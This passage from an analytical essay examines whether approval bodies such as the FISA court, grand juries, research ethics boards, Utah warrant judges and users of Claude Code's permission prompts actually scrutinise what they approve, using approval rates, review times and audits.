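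There are only seven of these cases, but they are the closest thing in the published record to the deterrence that the court's defenders describe. Each time, the government retreated after it faced the prospect of an outsider arguing against it. It may have expected to lose, wanted to avoid the delay, or preferred not to risk a ruling that would bind it later. The table lists each outcome as an ordinary modification or denial.

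### The record denials of 2017

In April 2018 several news outlets reported that the court had denied a record number of applications in President Trump's first year. The Washington Times (2018) compared 26 full denials in 2017 with a total of 21 in the roughly 40 years before he took office.

The 26 is the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' figure for all types of application, and it includes drafts that the government withdrew. The Justice Department's reports count only final applications and record 11 denials between 1979 and 2016. The total of 21 must therefore include some of the Administrative Office's newer figures, such as the nine denials it reported for 2016. For almost all of the earlier period, nobody published the number of drafts that the government withdrew, and there may have been hundreds or hardly any.

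When the same counting method is used for each year, the court's denials in 2017 were not a meaningful record. By the Justice Department's method, the court denied no final applications in either 2016 or 2017. By the Administrative Office's method, denials rose from nine to 26, but 2016 was the first full year for which the office had published a count, and the number rose again to 30 in 2018.

The same newspaper reported that the court approved 71% of applications in 2017, down from 79% the year before. Those rates count only approvals on first submission, and the government received an order in more than 98% of cases. A reader who compared the 71% and 79% rates with the familiar 99.97% might wrongly conclude that the court had started rejecting more than a quarter of requests.

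The rise from 2016 to 2017 was real, however, and people disagreed about its cause. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, attributed it to tougher review, writing in *U.S. Courts Release 2017 FISA Report* (2018) that scrutiny of applications had "increased substantially". The Foreign Policy Research Institute thought that plausible because the judges knew of the public criticism, but it also considered that the government might be using its powers more aggressively.

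The institute's other explanation is that circumstances change. For example, a foreign suspect might leave the United States while the court is considering a draft, so that the government no longer needs the order. The institute says the Administrative Office would record this as a denial, but under the office's published rules that would happen only if the court had also told the government that it would not grant the request. The institute is still right that an outsider can't check how the court applied the rule in a given case.

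The choice between the two methods also affects comparisons between courts. When emptywheel concluded that the FISC was less of a rubber stamp than the ordinary courts in 2016, it relied on the Administrative Office's count of eight denied surveillance and search applications. The ordinary courts' wiretap figures probably cover only formal requests. If so, the comparable FISC figure is the Justice Department's count of zero denials.

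Even officials mix up the categories. The letter to Congress that accompanied the 2018 report said the court had granted 1,318 applications without modification, but that was the number it received. The report itself gives the number granted without modification as 985.

### Why applications fell

The total across all categories fell from 1,010 in 2019 to 352 in 2024, and the figures in the table fell by 83% between 2016 and 2025. The steepest drop came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic and the first full year after the Justice Department's inspector general exposed serious errors in approved applications. Either might have led agents to file fewer applications, but the number had already been falling for three years and has not recovered.

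Applications for electronic surveillance fell by about 81% between 2017 and 2025. The number of people targeted is reported only in bands, which show that it fell by at most about two-thirds and may hardly have fallen at all. The government may be putting more people into each application, or renewing orders less often.

Some surveillance may also have moved to Section 702, under which no judge rules on individual targets. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives an estimated 349,823 targets under that section in 2025, up from 291,824 a year earlier. Section 702 could replace only some individual applications, because it covers foreigners abroad and most individual applications concern people in the United States. ODNI lists general reasons why its statistics change, including world events, changing priorities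 and new technology, and says that it often can't disclose more without revealing sensitive information.

A falling number of applications could even mean better review, if the FBI now discards its weak cases first. The judges would then probably change fewer of the remaining applications. They did in 2023 and 2024, when the share granted as proposed rose to 74%, but that share fell sharply in 2025.

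### Surveillance that never reached the court

These figures cover only surveillance that the government asked the court to approve. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without asking the FISC. *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, and James Robertson, one of the court's judges, resigned within days, reportedly in protest. The administration brought the programme under the court's orders in January 2007.

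Throughout those years the Justice Department kept sending Congress its annual count. Even if the count was accurate and the judges were diligent, the approval rate would not have shown that the government was bypassing them. Sign-off can protect people only if those who need permission ask for it. Checking whether they do requires comparing the list of requests with a record of the surveillance itself.

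Other surveillance does not legally require a judge to approve each target. In its report for 2023, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts listed three certifications under Section 702 and said that the court modified all of them, so the court was evidently not approving them automatically. But certifications like these govern the collection of communications from hundreds of thousands of people, and the three count the same as three wiretap applications in that year's total of 363 submissions. The FBI also sends companies national security letters, which demand certain customer records without a judge's approval. It made about 29,200 requests through these letters in 2025, more than a hundred for every application to the court for surveillance or a search.

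### When grand juries began to refuse

Federal grand juries, which lawyers have long joked would indict a ham sandwich if a prosecutor asked, give some idea of what happens when proposals change. A grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who decide whether there is probable cause to charge someone with a serious crime. Like a FISC judge, they usually hear only the government's side, and neither a judge nor a defence lawyer is in the room. In 2010, federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases and grand juries declined to indict in 11, according to Bureau of Justice Statistics figures, though not all of the 162,000 went before a grand jury.

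In 2025 grand juries in Washington began to refuse indictments. Prosecutors there were seeking felony charges over confrontations with federal officers that their office might once have treated as minor. Three grand juries in succession declined to indict Sidney Reid, whom prosecutors accused of assaulting an FBI agent. Another declined to indict Sean Dunn, who had thrown a sandwich at a border officer. Prosecutors brought both cases again as misdemeanours, which need no grand jury, and trial juries acquitted both defendants. That December, two grand juries in Virginia refused, a week apart, to indict Letitia James, New York's attorney general, whom Trump had publicly urged the Justice Department to prosecute.

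The refusals suggest that the old approval rate was high in large part because prosecutors had usually dropped weak cases before a grand jury saw them. The grand jury's rules had not changed, and ordinary citizens were able to say no after hearing only one side. Clarke's argument about the FISC likewise implies that the court would refuse more applications if the government suddenly became careless in preparing them.

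But the jurors may have changed as well. Many people in Washington resented the federal agents on their streets, and grand jurors might have refused cases that they would have approved a year earlier. The acquittals don't settle the matter, since the trial jurors came from the same city. In the James case, another Virginia grand jury had indicted her that October, and the government sought a new indictment only because a judge had thrown out the first over the prosecutor's unlawful appointment. One grand jury found probable cause and two others did not, so the outcome depended at least partly on who reviewed the case or how the prosecutors presented it.

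## What research ethics boards reject and what they change

In the earliest known survey of what American ethics boards do with proposals, in 1969, interviewers spoke to one person at each of 300 biomedical boards. Of those boards, 34% had never modified or rejected a project, according to *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a National Academies digest of research on the boards.

Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum ran a more thorough survey for a federal commission, covering proposals that boards reviewed in the year to June 1975. They drew 61 institutions from a list of more than 420 and interviewed over 2,000 researchers, more than 800 board members and almost 1,000 people who had taken part in studies or consented on someone else's behalf. The boards had modified or requested more information on 50% of the projects and approved 44% as submitted. Data were missing for the other 6%. Boards varied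 widely, with 14% modifying every study and 22% modifying no more than a third.

The 50% includes both researchers who answered a question and changed nothing and researchers who redesigned their experiments.

Chlebowski's 1984 study of one American teaching hospital separates first decisions from final outcomes better. Over 12 months the hospital's board approved 27.9% of 168 new protocols without comment and 64.4% with comments. It deferred the remaining 13 and disapproved none. Researchers resubmitted nine of the deferred protocols, which the board then approved, and dropped the other four. The final approval rate was about 98%, and the four dropped protocols don't appear as refusals, much as the Justice Department's count omits the surveillance court's abandoned drafts. The board approved at least 28% of protocols as first submitted, and possibly more, since a comment need not require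 a change.

In 1998 Bell, Whiton and Connelly reported on a survey of research ethics boards for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They sent questionnaires to the chairs of 491 boards, and 394 replied. *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, a report by the American Association of University Professors, cites an NIH study, evidently this one, as showing that boards reject few proposals outright but approve fewer than 20% as submitted.

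Boards approved political scientists' protocols far more readily. In a 1987 survey described by the National Academies, heads of political science departments reported that boards had cleared 159 of their protocols without change and 22 after changes, and had denied none. That is a first-submission approval rate of 88%. Fewer than half of the department heads replied, so the figure is rough, but the gap between 88% and under 20% is too wide for the low response rate alone to explain. Part of the reason is probably that political science research rarely involves physical procedures such as injections.

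### How often committees elsewhere refuse

Research ethics committees considered 2,445 applications at full meetings in the year to March 2024, according to the UK Health Research Authority's *Annual report research ethics committees RECs England*. On first review, they gave a provisional opinion to 70% of applications other than drug trials, down from 73% the year before. A provisional opinion means that the researcher must address ethical issues or supply more information before the committee decides, so at most 30% of these applications passed at the first attempt.

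A committee can give a drug trial only a provisional opinion at first review, because the applicant has to receive the committee's decision together with the medicines regulator's. The first-submission approval rate for drug trials is therefore zero, however good the applications are. Of 608 trials that received a provisional opinion, 574 (94%) later received a favourable one and 27 (4%) an unfavourable one.

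Committees in other countries also reject few proposals, although their counting differs. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* covers 25 committees in 1994. It leaves out 16 proposals that the committees rejected and 48 that applicants withdrew before approval. Applicants may have withdrawn some of the 48 because they expected a rejection, and others because they lost their funding.

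Staff at an Israeli military board screen proposals before the board meets. *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* reports that between 2013 and 2015 the screeners turned away 13 proposals for insurmountable flaws, and the board then refused 19 of the 321 it decided. The refusal rate was 6% for the board alone and nearly 10% counting the screeners' refusals. Most institutions don't publish what happens at the screening stage, if they have one.

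The table also includes an Italian and a Kyrgyz committee. *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* examines the Italian committee, and *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* analyses the Kyrgyz committee's letters to applicants.

| Committee | Period | Proposals | Approved with no change required | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
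| US teaching hospital | published 1984 | 168 | 28% | 0 |
| 25 French committees | 1994 | 976 | 31% | 16, outside the 976 |
| Israeli military board | 2013–15 | 321 | 52% | 19 (6%) |
| Italian committee | 2014–18 | 822 | 54% | 20 (2%) |
| Kyrgyz committee | 2018–22 | 138 | 55% | 0 |
| English committees, drug trials | 2023–24 | 608 | 0%, by rule | 27 (4%) |

The share of proposals approved unchanged ranges from zero to more than half, while the share refused ranges from zero to 6%. A committee that dislikes a proposal can nearly always request changes instead of refusing it, and the applicant nearly always prefers to comply.

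*Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* describes an exception, a board that did not approve 56 (26%) of the 215 proposals it decided over five years. But 50 of the 56 had gone through expedited review, in which an American board can't disapprove a study. Either the board worked under different rules or its "not approved" category included outcomes short of refusal, such as a researcher giving up. The unapproved proposals had been through more rounds of revision than the approved ones, which fits the second explanation.

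### What boards ask researchers to change

If committees do their work by changing proposals, the value of that work depends on what they change. In the Kyrgyz letters, 46% of the recommendations concerned the collection, protection and storage of data, 27% participants' protection and rights, and 27% the design of the study. The Italian committee requested revisions mainly over legal and administrative points, the information and consent procedures for patients, and privacy.

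The ethics committee at a Thai faculty of tropical medicine paid more attention to method. According to *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, between 2010 and 2013 it gave 85% of clinical studies approval subject to revisions, deferred 13% and refused 2%. It commented on the methodology of over 90% of the clinical studies and on the sample size of about half.

Most of the changes that ethics boards in the United States make are to the consent form, which tells people what they would be agreeing to. This was already true in 1975. Gray and his colleagues scored consent forms for readability and completeness before and after review and found no significant difference on either. Because the boards had changed consent forms the most, this result weakens the case for counting modifications as protection.

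Later studies are even less favourable. *Consent form heterogeneity in cancer trials* (2013) compared the forms issued by the national groups that run US cancer trials with the versions that local boards approved, and found that the forms seemed to become longer and less readable during local review. A longer form isn't always worse, since a board that insists on disclosing a serious risk also adds length. But other comparisons suggest that much of the editing has nothing to do with risk. Ravina, Deuel and colleagues (2010), in *Local IRB Review of a Multicenter Trial*, examined local boards' changes to the consent form for a Parkinson's disease trial and classed 76% of them as standard institutional material.

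*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* follows two studies, one submitted to 19 boards and the other to 16. Only two boards in each group asked for an amendment to the protocol. The boards requested 65 changes to the consent documents, and 23 of those (35%) concerned readability, syntax, usage or grammar. Some of the other 42 may well have mattered to participants. The board at each study's coordinating centre asked for the most changes, 19 for one study and 15 for the other, and no later board asked for more than ten.

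Editing can also do harm. Relias Media's *QA program checks consent form accuracy* describes a review of cancer-trial consent forms in which 10% had serious anomalies that could affect how well participants understood the trial. Some anomalies came from standard paragraphs that local boards required, and others from text that staff had pasted in from another trial's form.

### Engagement or paperwork

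Board members tend to see frequent changes as a sign of engagement. A board that returns most proposals must at least have looked at them, and asking researchers to explain a sample size or tighten data storage requires some understanding of the study. In the 1975 survey, between 96% and 99% of researchers and board members, depending on their role and field, agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent. But 49% of researchers in the behavioural and social sciences thought that boards made judgments they weren't qualified to make, and the boards that asked for the most information and changes were less popular. Applicants' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether review is substantive, since applicants would also be satisfied with a board that approved everything unchanged.

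Critics answer that boards edit what is easy to edit. Dolly Katz, a researcher at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, needed approval from 36 boards for a tuberculosis study. She told Relias Media, a publisher of medical trade newsletters, that most of the changes to her consent documents had little to do with participants' safety and seemed aimed more at protecting the institution. In its article *IRBs tie up study with informed consent changes*, she advised other boards to check that consent language met the federal requirements, but otherwise "do not fuss" with it. Katz had a grievance as an applicant, but she also sat on her own agency's board.

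Recordings of board meetings allow a more direct check. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How Closely Do Institutional Review Boards Follow the Common Rule?*, recorded 20 meetings between 2006 and 2009 and compared the discussion of each protocol with the criteria in the federal regulations known as the Common Rule. Members discussed consent in 102 of 104 reviews and questioned it or asked for changes in 92. They were less thorough about risk. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, which cites the study as evidence that the system is "deeply and inherently flawed", reports that half the reviews included no comparison of risks with benefits. Among studies that posed more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways of reducing it.

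Lidz drew a milder conclusion. In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, he called the discussions thoughtful and serious but said they "just sometimes don't cover everything". He suggested that boards could leave consent forms to staff and spend the time on safety. The recordings also can't show what a member had settled with the researcher beforehand, or what everyone in the room thought too obvious to mention. Those explanations might account for some of the missing discussion of risk, but they seem less likely to explain why it was missing from half the reviews when members discussed the consent form in nearly all of them.

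Both readings may be right about different boards. When dozens of hospitals take part in one trial, they all have to follow the same protocol, so a local board that wants to change it is asking every other hospital to change as well. The consent form is the part it can change on its own. A committee that is the only reviewer of a local researcher's study has more freedom to change the design. The evidence that editing is mostly paperwork comes largely from multicentre trials, while the committees that commented most on method, such as the Thai one, were reviewing their own researchers' work. A count of changes that combines the two kinds of review is therefore not much use for judging either.

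### Telling a material change from a cosmetic one

Sorting requests by subject doesn't settle whether they matter. "Consent form" covers both a misplaced comma and a missing warning. A better test is to imagine the researchers running the study twice, once from the version they submitted and once from the version the board approved. The change is material if, in the second run:

- someone would face a different risk or receive different treatment, or
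- someone would learn something that might reasonably affect whether they take part.

A board approves what researchers will tell participants as well as what they will do to them, so changes to that information count in judging whether its review is substantive. The reviewers must also have caused the change, so a correction the researcher was going to make anyway does not count.

A consent form for an early cancer trial might say the drug "may shrink your tumour", although hardly anyone in previous trials benefited. If the board has the researcher write instead that patients are unlikely to benefit, only one sentence changes and the protocol stays the same. The change is still material, because a patient who was hoping for a cure might now decline.

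Suppose a hospital board replaces the sponsor's page on confidentiality with its own standard page, which promises the same protection in different words. The change is cosmetic because nobody would be treated differently or learn anything new, even though a whole page was edited and the applicant may have waited weeks for it. If the hospital's page left out a protection that the sponsor had promised, the change would be material, and for the worse. The test shows whether a change has consequences, but someone still has to judge whether they are good.

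A board's query about sample size may or may not change the study. If a researcher planning to enrol 400 patients can't justify the number and cuts it to 200, 200 fewer people face the risks of the trial. If the researcher justifies the 400 with a calculation, the study stays the same, however sensible the question was. A tally like the Thai committee's would count both exchanges as comments on sample size, so an outsider would need to compare the protocol before and after review to tell them apart.

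The query about the figure of 400 changed nothing, but it was still worth making because the board learned that the figure was justified. Such queries are evidence that a board looks at proposals, while material changes indicate that it also finds defects and gets them corrected.

Few published figures allow anything close to this test, and those in the Israeli military study probably come closest. The board required 190 revisions to 134 of the 302 proposals it approved, and 62 of the revisions added to the special precautions for soldiers who volunteer. Soldiers are used to following orders, so a rule that, say, a soldier's own commander may not recruit him would affect whether he felt free to refuse. If all 62 were like that, about a third of the revisions were material, and some of the other 128 may have been too.

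The Italian committee's record shows that a plain count of revisions can make a committee look more vigilant when it is sending more proposals back for smaller reasons. The committee asked for revisions to 47% of proposals in 2016 and 57% in 2018. Over the same period, revisions that the study classes as major fell from 37% of all proposals to 19%, and rejections fell from ten to none. Better applications could explain the drop in major revisions, but then it is odd that fewer applications passed unchanged. When the US courts count the surveillance court's modifications, they try to leave out trivial edits.

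### Boards that the applicant pays

Independent boards charge for their reviews, and the dispute over them is partly about whether these differences depend on who pays. GAO reports that independent boards reviewed 25% of US research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Over the same period, the number of independent boards fell as companies merged into larger groups such as WCG and Advarra, partly with private equity money.

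Federal policy may have encouraged the growth. In 2016 NIH announced that it expected a single board to review each multi-site study it funds, and since 2020 a similar requirement has applied to research that the US health department supports at more than one institution. Researchers cited by GAO expected these policies to favour independent boards, which have more experience of reviewing for many sites at once.

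The case against independent boards is that a sponsor whose trial is refused or delayed can take its next one to a competitor, so a strict board risks losing customers. A university board doesn't depend on fees in the same way, but it works for an institution that wants the researcher's grants, and its members may work alongside the applicant. Defenders can also point out that an independent board has a reputation to lose. GAO reported in 2009 that its undercover investigators had got one of three independent boards to approve a fictitious device. That board then stopped taking new drug and device studies and later closed. GAO didn't test university boards, so its results can't show how the two types compare.

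Comparing approval rates wouldn't settle the argument either. Drug companies must submit an application to the Food and Drug Administration before testing an investigational drug on people, and they employ specialists to write protocols. Their proposals may need fewer corrections than a junior academic's first study, whoever reviews them.

Replacing local boards with a single one also steeply reduces the number of modifications, though participants may be no less safe. If one board reviews a trial in place of 35, most of the grammatical corrections and hospital boilerplate disappear. A fair comparison would count only material changes, in trials of similar risk, at both kinds of board.

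Federal regulators aren't set up to make that comparison. Neither agency that oversees the boards sorts them by type, so GAO did so using the boards' names and addresses and further research into who ran them. GAO also found no validated measures of how well a board protects people. The most detailed evidence on what members discuss, the recordings by Lidz and his colleagues, comes from large medical institutions. GAO recommended in 2023 that the agencies find ways to measure the boards' effectiveness, and the health department agreed.

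## How long reviewers take and what they open

Police in Utah submit nearly all their search warrant applications through a state website, which records to the second when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides it. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to measure how long judges spent on each application. The data cover 33,465 submissions by more than 3,200 officers to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. About 2,700 of these were resubmissions, made after a judge had denied the application or the officer had withdrawn it.

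Each application rests on an affidavit, the officer's sworn account of the reasons for the search. The judge must decide whether it shows probable cause, which here means good reason to expect evidence of a crime in the place the officer wants to search. As at the surveillance court, nobody argues against the application.

The most useful timestamp records when the judge opens the file. Other states may record when an application arrives or when a judge decides it, but the time between the two includes any time the application waited in a queue. The researchers know of no other state that also records the opening.

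De Figueiredo and colleagues explain in an appendix that Utah's public safety department released the timestamps only after an administrative appeal. The court database of affidavits does not permit automatic downloading, so the researchers saved the documents one at a time. They could get only approved affidavits, because the state appears to delete the others within weeks or months. They therefore know how long judges took to deny applications, but not what those applications contained.

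### Three minutes per warrant

Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved more than 93% on first submission and more than 98% eventually. With withdrawn applications included, the rates were 90% and 97%.

The median review lasted 3 minutes 3 seconds, and judges finished more than one in ten within a minute. The table gives times from opening to outcome, in minutes and seconds.

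| Outcome | Submissions | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

Judges took more than twice as long to deny an application as to approve one. A denial could be quicker, since a judge can refuse after finding one missing element but must check them all to approve. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down if something looks wrong. But the software asks for a reason only when a judge denies an application, so part of the difference may be time spent typing. If judges had to give written reasons for approvals too, the two times would be easier to compare.

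The withdrawn applications had typically been open for more than six minutes when the officer withdrew them. Some officers may have done so after hearing from the judge, much as government lawyers drop drafts at the surveillance court. The researchers left these applications out of their main figures because they couldn't attribute withdrawals to a judge's decision, but they accept that judges would probably have denied most of them.

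The recorded time usually overstates how long a judge spent reading, because it includes phone calls, interruptions and the time the judge takes to prepare the warrant. It could also be too short. Some judges said the software had thrown them out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the clock. The researchers found no sign of this, but admit that they probably couldn't have seen it in their data.

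### Reading an affidavit in three minutes

Adults read nonfiction silently at about 238 words a minute, according to a review of 190 studies. At that speed, a judge reads 714 words in three minutes. The median approved affidavit has 979 words, so the judge would read about 73% of it and have no time left to think about it or prepare the warrant.

Judges probably read legal documents faster than most adults, and they may not need to read every word. Besides the facts of the case, each affidavit includes standard form wording, a passage on the officer's training and experience, and a description of what the police want to search and seize. The researchers subtracted the form's 188 words, and separately used a language model to pick out the factual passages. The table shows how long the median affidavit would take to read at three speeds.

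| What the judge reads | Words | At 238 words a minute | At 350 | At 650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole affidavit | 979 | 4:07 | 2:48 | 1:30 |
| All but the standard form | 791 | 3:19 | 2:16 | 1:13 |
| The facts only | 465 | 1:57 | 1:20 | 0:43 |

De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved affidavits or did not read them in full. The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds, so this conclusion holds up if judges read at up to about 350 words a minute. It looks weaker at 650 words a minute, because a judge could then finish the typical affidavit in less time than three-quarters of approvals took. But people generally reach such speeds by scanning for particular words, and comprehension suffers, according to the reading research the article cites.

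If judges read affidavits in full, longer ones should take longer to review. The correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, but a few files that judges left open for hours can hide a stronger relationship among the rest. When the researchers controlled for the type of warrant, the judge and other factors, each extra word added about a tenth of a second. That is about 600 words a minute, which is again closer to scanning than to reading.

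### How judges explain the speed

Judges, lawyers and academics who saw early results objected that many warrants need little reading. Their best example was drink-driving cases, where officers who want a driver's blood tested submit almost identical affidavits and need an answer quickly because the alcohol is leaving the driver's body. Judges did approve these warrants faster, in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds, but leaving them out raised the median approval time only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds.

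Leaving out resubmissions, where a judge may only need to check that the officer has fixed a known fault, changed the median by three seconds.

Officers investigating a group of suspects sometimes file several affidavits that differ only in a name or an address. A judge who has read the first carefully can reasonably review the rest quickly. To test this, the researchers compared the wording of all approved affidavits and removed any that were at least 90% similar to another. The median review time fell to 2 minutes 38 seconds instead of rising. However, this also removed the first affidavit in each matching group, which a careful judge would have read slowly. Removing only the later copies would have been a better test.

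The reply about template wording is the most persuasive. A judge who went straight to the facts could read them at ordinary speed in just under two minutes, leaving almost a minute of the typical approval time for everything else. But some serious defects lie outside the facts. For example, an officer may have good grounds to search one room but ask to search the whole house, and the judge will notice only by comparing the facts with the list of what the officer is asking for.

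Experience may also explain some of the speed. Review times fell by about 13 seconds for every year a judge had been on the bench. Judges who were former criminal defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster on average than other judges, perhaps because they knew which faults to look for. But a judge who had stopped paying attention after ten years would also be quicker, and the timestamps don't show whether a judge is fast because of skill or inattention.

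Finally, judges probably do little of the work outside the system, since they told the researchers that they rarely give affidavits to clerks and only occasionally speak to the officer before deciding. In some districts a prosecutor commonly checks an application before the judge sees it. This may improve the application, but it isn't review by the judge. The data also omit the few applications that officers still file in person, which tend to concern complex, high-profile investigations, where one would most expect a long review.

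### Judges who see similar applications

Utah's judges take turns on call for a week, two weeks or a month at a time, depending on the district. Over several years, judges in the same district should therefore receive a similar mix of applications. This partly controls for the selection effect, because if officers submit only strong applications, every judge's approval rate should rise by about the same amount.

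Some judges approved nearly all the applications they received, while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80%. Review times varied even more. In the most extreme cases, one judge's median review time was nine or ten times that of the fastest judge in the same district. Twenty judges had medians of two minutes or less, and a few had medians of around one minute.

As de Figueiredo and colleagues point out, these differences show that not all Utah judges are rubber stamps. They also show that whether police get a warrant depends partly on who is on call, though police behaviour may also affect the gap. Officers told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. A strict judge might then receive fewer doubtful applications and a lenient one more, which would make their approval rates more alike than their standards.

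### What the fastest approvals contained

The researchers found 1,863 applications that judges had approved within a minute, not counting drink-driving warrants and resubmissions. The affidavits were not unusually short. The median was 1,008 words, which would take a judge over a minute and a half to read even at 650 words a minute, and the longest was 10,664 words.

The researchers picked 40 of these at random and read them. Some were short or mostly about the officer's experience, so a quick decision was reasonable. Others were long and detailed. One officer's affidavit used nearly 2,700 words to justify entering at night without knocking, and the judge approved it in 46 seconds. Reading it in that time would require a pace of about 3,500 words a minute.

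Many of the faults they found were minor, such as confusing prose or a failure to name the suspected crime. One officer who clearly needed an arrest warrant had applied for a search warrant instead. More seriously, several judges had allowed broad searches of phones and other digital data without enough facts to support them or proper limits on what police could look at.

In one case a judge took 39 seconds over an application to search a phone. The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly, listing a rose gold iPhone as the "premises" to search, and the judge seems to have let the software copy the officer's entries into the warrant. The warrant authorised police to seize a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector but did not identify the owner, although the facts in the application named a person. The researchers think the mistake was probably harmless, but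 anyone who had read the one-page order with moderate care would have noticed it.

Because the sample came only from fast approvals, it can't show that slower reviews catch more. The researchers also read a random sample of 231 approved warrants from the whole set. They thought most were justified but found similar faults in several. One allowed police to take DNA from two people after finding a stolen gun under a car seat, with no explanation of why DNA was relevant. The researchers don't give the share of faulty warrants in either sample, so their examples show that judges approve some defective applications, but not how often or whether speed is the cause.

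### The limits of a time log

A time log can show that a full reading was impossible, as when the judge approved nearly 2,700 words in 46 seconds. The judge may have had a good reason to skip most of the text, but would need to explain it.

A long review proves much less, partly because some flaws are not in the text. In March 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor after forcing their way into her home under a warrant. According to news reports that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, the judge signed five warrants in twelve minutes, an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds each. That pace is fairly ordinary by Utah's standards. The affidavit contained little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous enough to justify entering without knocking, and a judge who took longer might have caught that. But investigators found that officers had lied under oath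 to get the warrant, and a judge could have spent an hour on the affidavit without learning that.

Warrant reviews were also quick before electronic systems. In the early 1980s, researchers led by Richard Van Duizend watched 84 warrant proceedings in person and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds. Utah's judges, who reviewed warrants on screen, took a little longer, but they were shocked to learn that any review took less than a minute. The Utah researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate the time they spend.

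### Inside the ethics board's meeting

The reading-speed check is harder to apply to an ethics board, because members do much of their reading before they meet. At the Thai committee described in *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, every member receives the protocol and a checklist. Two or three primary reviewers then go through the protocol in detail with a longer checklist.

Lidz and colleagues recorded 104 protocol reviews at 20 meetings, or about five per meeting. If a meeting lasted two hours, each protocol would get about 23 minutes. A 60-page protocol of 15,000 words would take more than an hour to read at 238 words a minute, so the quality of the discussion depends on what members read beforehand. A member who hadn't opened the file could still attend the discussion and vote.

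Recordings of board meetings show that members rarely discussed plans for monitoring data or the protection of vulnerable people, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. When researchers excluded whole groups of people from their studies without explaining why, the board didn't discuss it in 60% of cases. Yet boards quite often criticised a study's design and asked for changes, which many people regard as outside their job. So these boards could scrutinise studies in detail, but they did so unevenly.

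A recording also doesn't show that every member took a real part in the decision. The article *Institutional Review Board Assessment* warns that a few people often dominate because of their authority, expertise or personality. A long discussion may therefore reflect the views of only two of twelve members.

Official minutes are less useful than recordings. Federal rules require them to show who attended, what the board did and how many members voted each way. They must also give the basis for requiring changes to a study or disapproving it, but not for approving it. An outsider who reads that a board approved a protocol by twelve votes to none can't tell how many of the twelve had read it. The article suggests reviewing recordings or surveying members about whether their colleagues listen to them. Logs from the software that boards use to share documents could at least show who opened the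 file, as Utah's system does for judges.

### Approving what an AI agent does

People now also sign off on individual actions by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on its user's computer. According to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent by default asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. The company says that repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

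Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Utah's judges approved 93% of first submissions, but the two rates are hard to compare. Officers lose time when a judge refuses them, so they have a reason to hold back weak applications, whereas a rule requires the agent to ask about many harmless actions. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which attentive users would approve too.

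The other 3% are hard to interpret too. A user may refuse a safe command because he wants the agent to solve the problem differently. A single average also doesn't show whether people become less careful with practice. Finding out would require following the same users from their first session and comparing how they treat risky requests over time. Experiments on vigilance and habituation address the same problem more directly, because the experimenter knows which requests were bad.

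Timing each decision would be more informative for long requests than for short ones. Someone reading at 238 words a minute reads about eight words in two seconds. That is enough for a short command to list the files in a folder, so a two-second approval of one doesn't show whether the user read it. A user who approves a 300-word script in two seconds can't have read it. The log would also need to record whether the user opened the full script or saw only a summary.

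Anthropic gave the 97% figure as a reason for making auto mode, which lets the agent work for longer without asking the user, the default on several of its plans. The company says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since interruptions make its product less useful. It also reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). This measures output, and the people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive.

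If Anthropic is right that users had been approving requests out of habit, users lose little protection when the requests stop. But the change replaces what Baum and Laux would call a gate with, at most, a veto, which users can exercise only if they are watching.

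## Audits of cases that had been approved

Finding out whether an approved application was true requires checking it against the evidence afterward. The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), did this with 29 applications that the surveillance court had approved. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports problems with all 29, but the department and DOJ OIG disagreed about how much the problems mattered.

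### A document for every fact

The surveillance court relies on the government's declaration that the facts in an application are sound. In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications from FBI counterterrorism investigations. In April 2001 the FBI responded with the Woods Procedures, a set of rules meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate".

The case agent must keep a Woods File with a document supporting each factual claim in the application. If the application relies on an informant, the agent must check its description of the informant's reliability with the colleague who handles that informant. When the FBI applies to renew an order, the agent must verify the old facts again. The agent's supervisor reviews the file, and both sign a form confirming that the documents support every claim.

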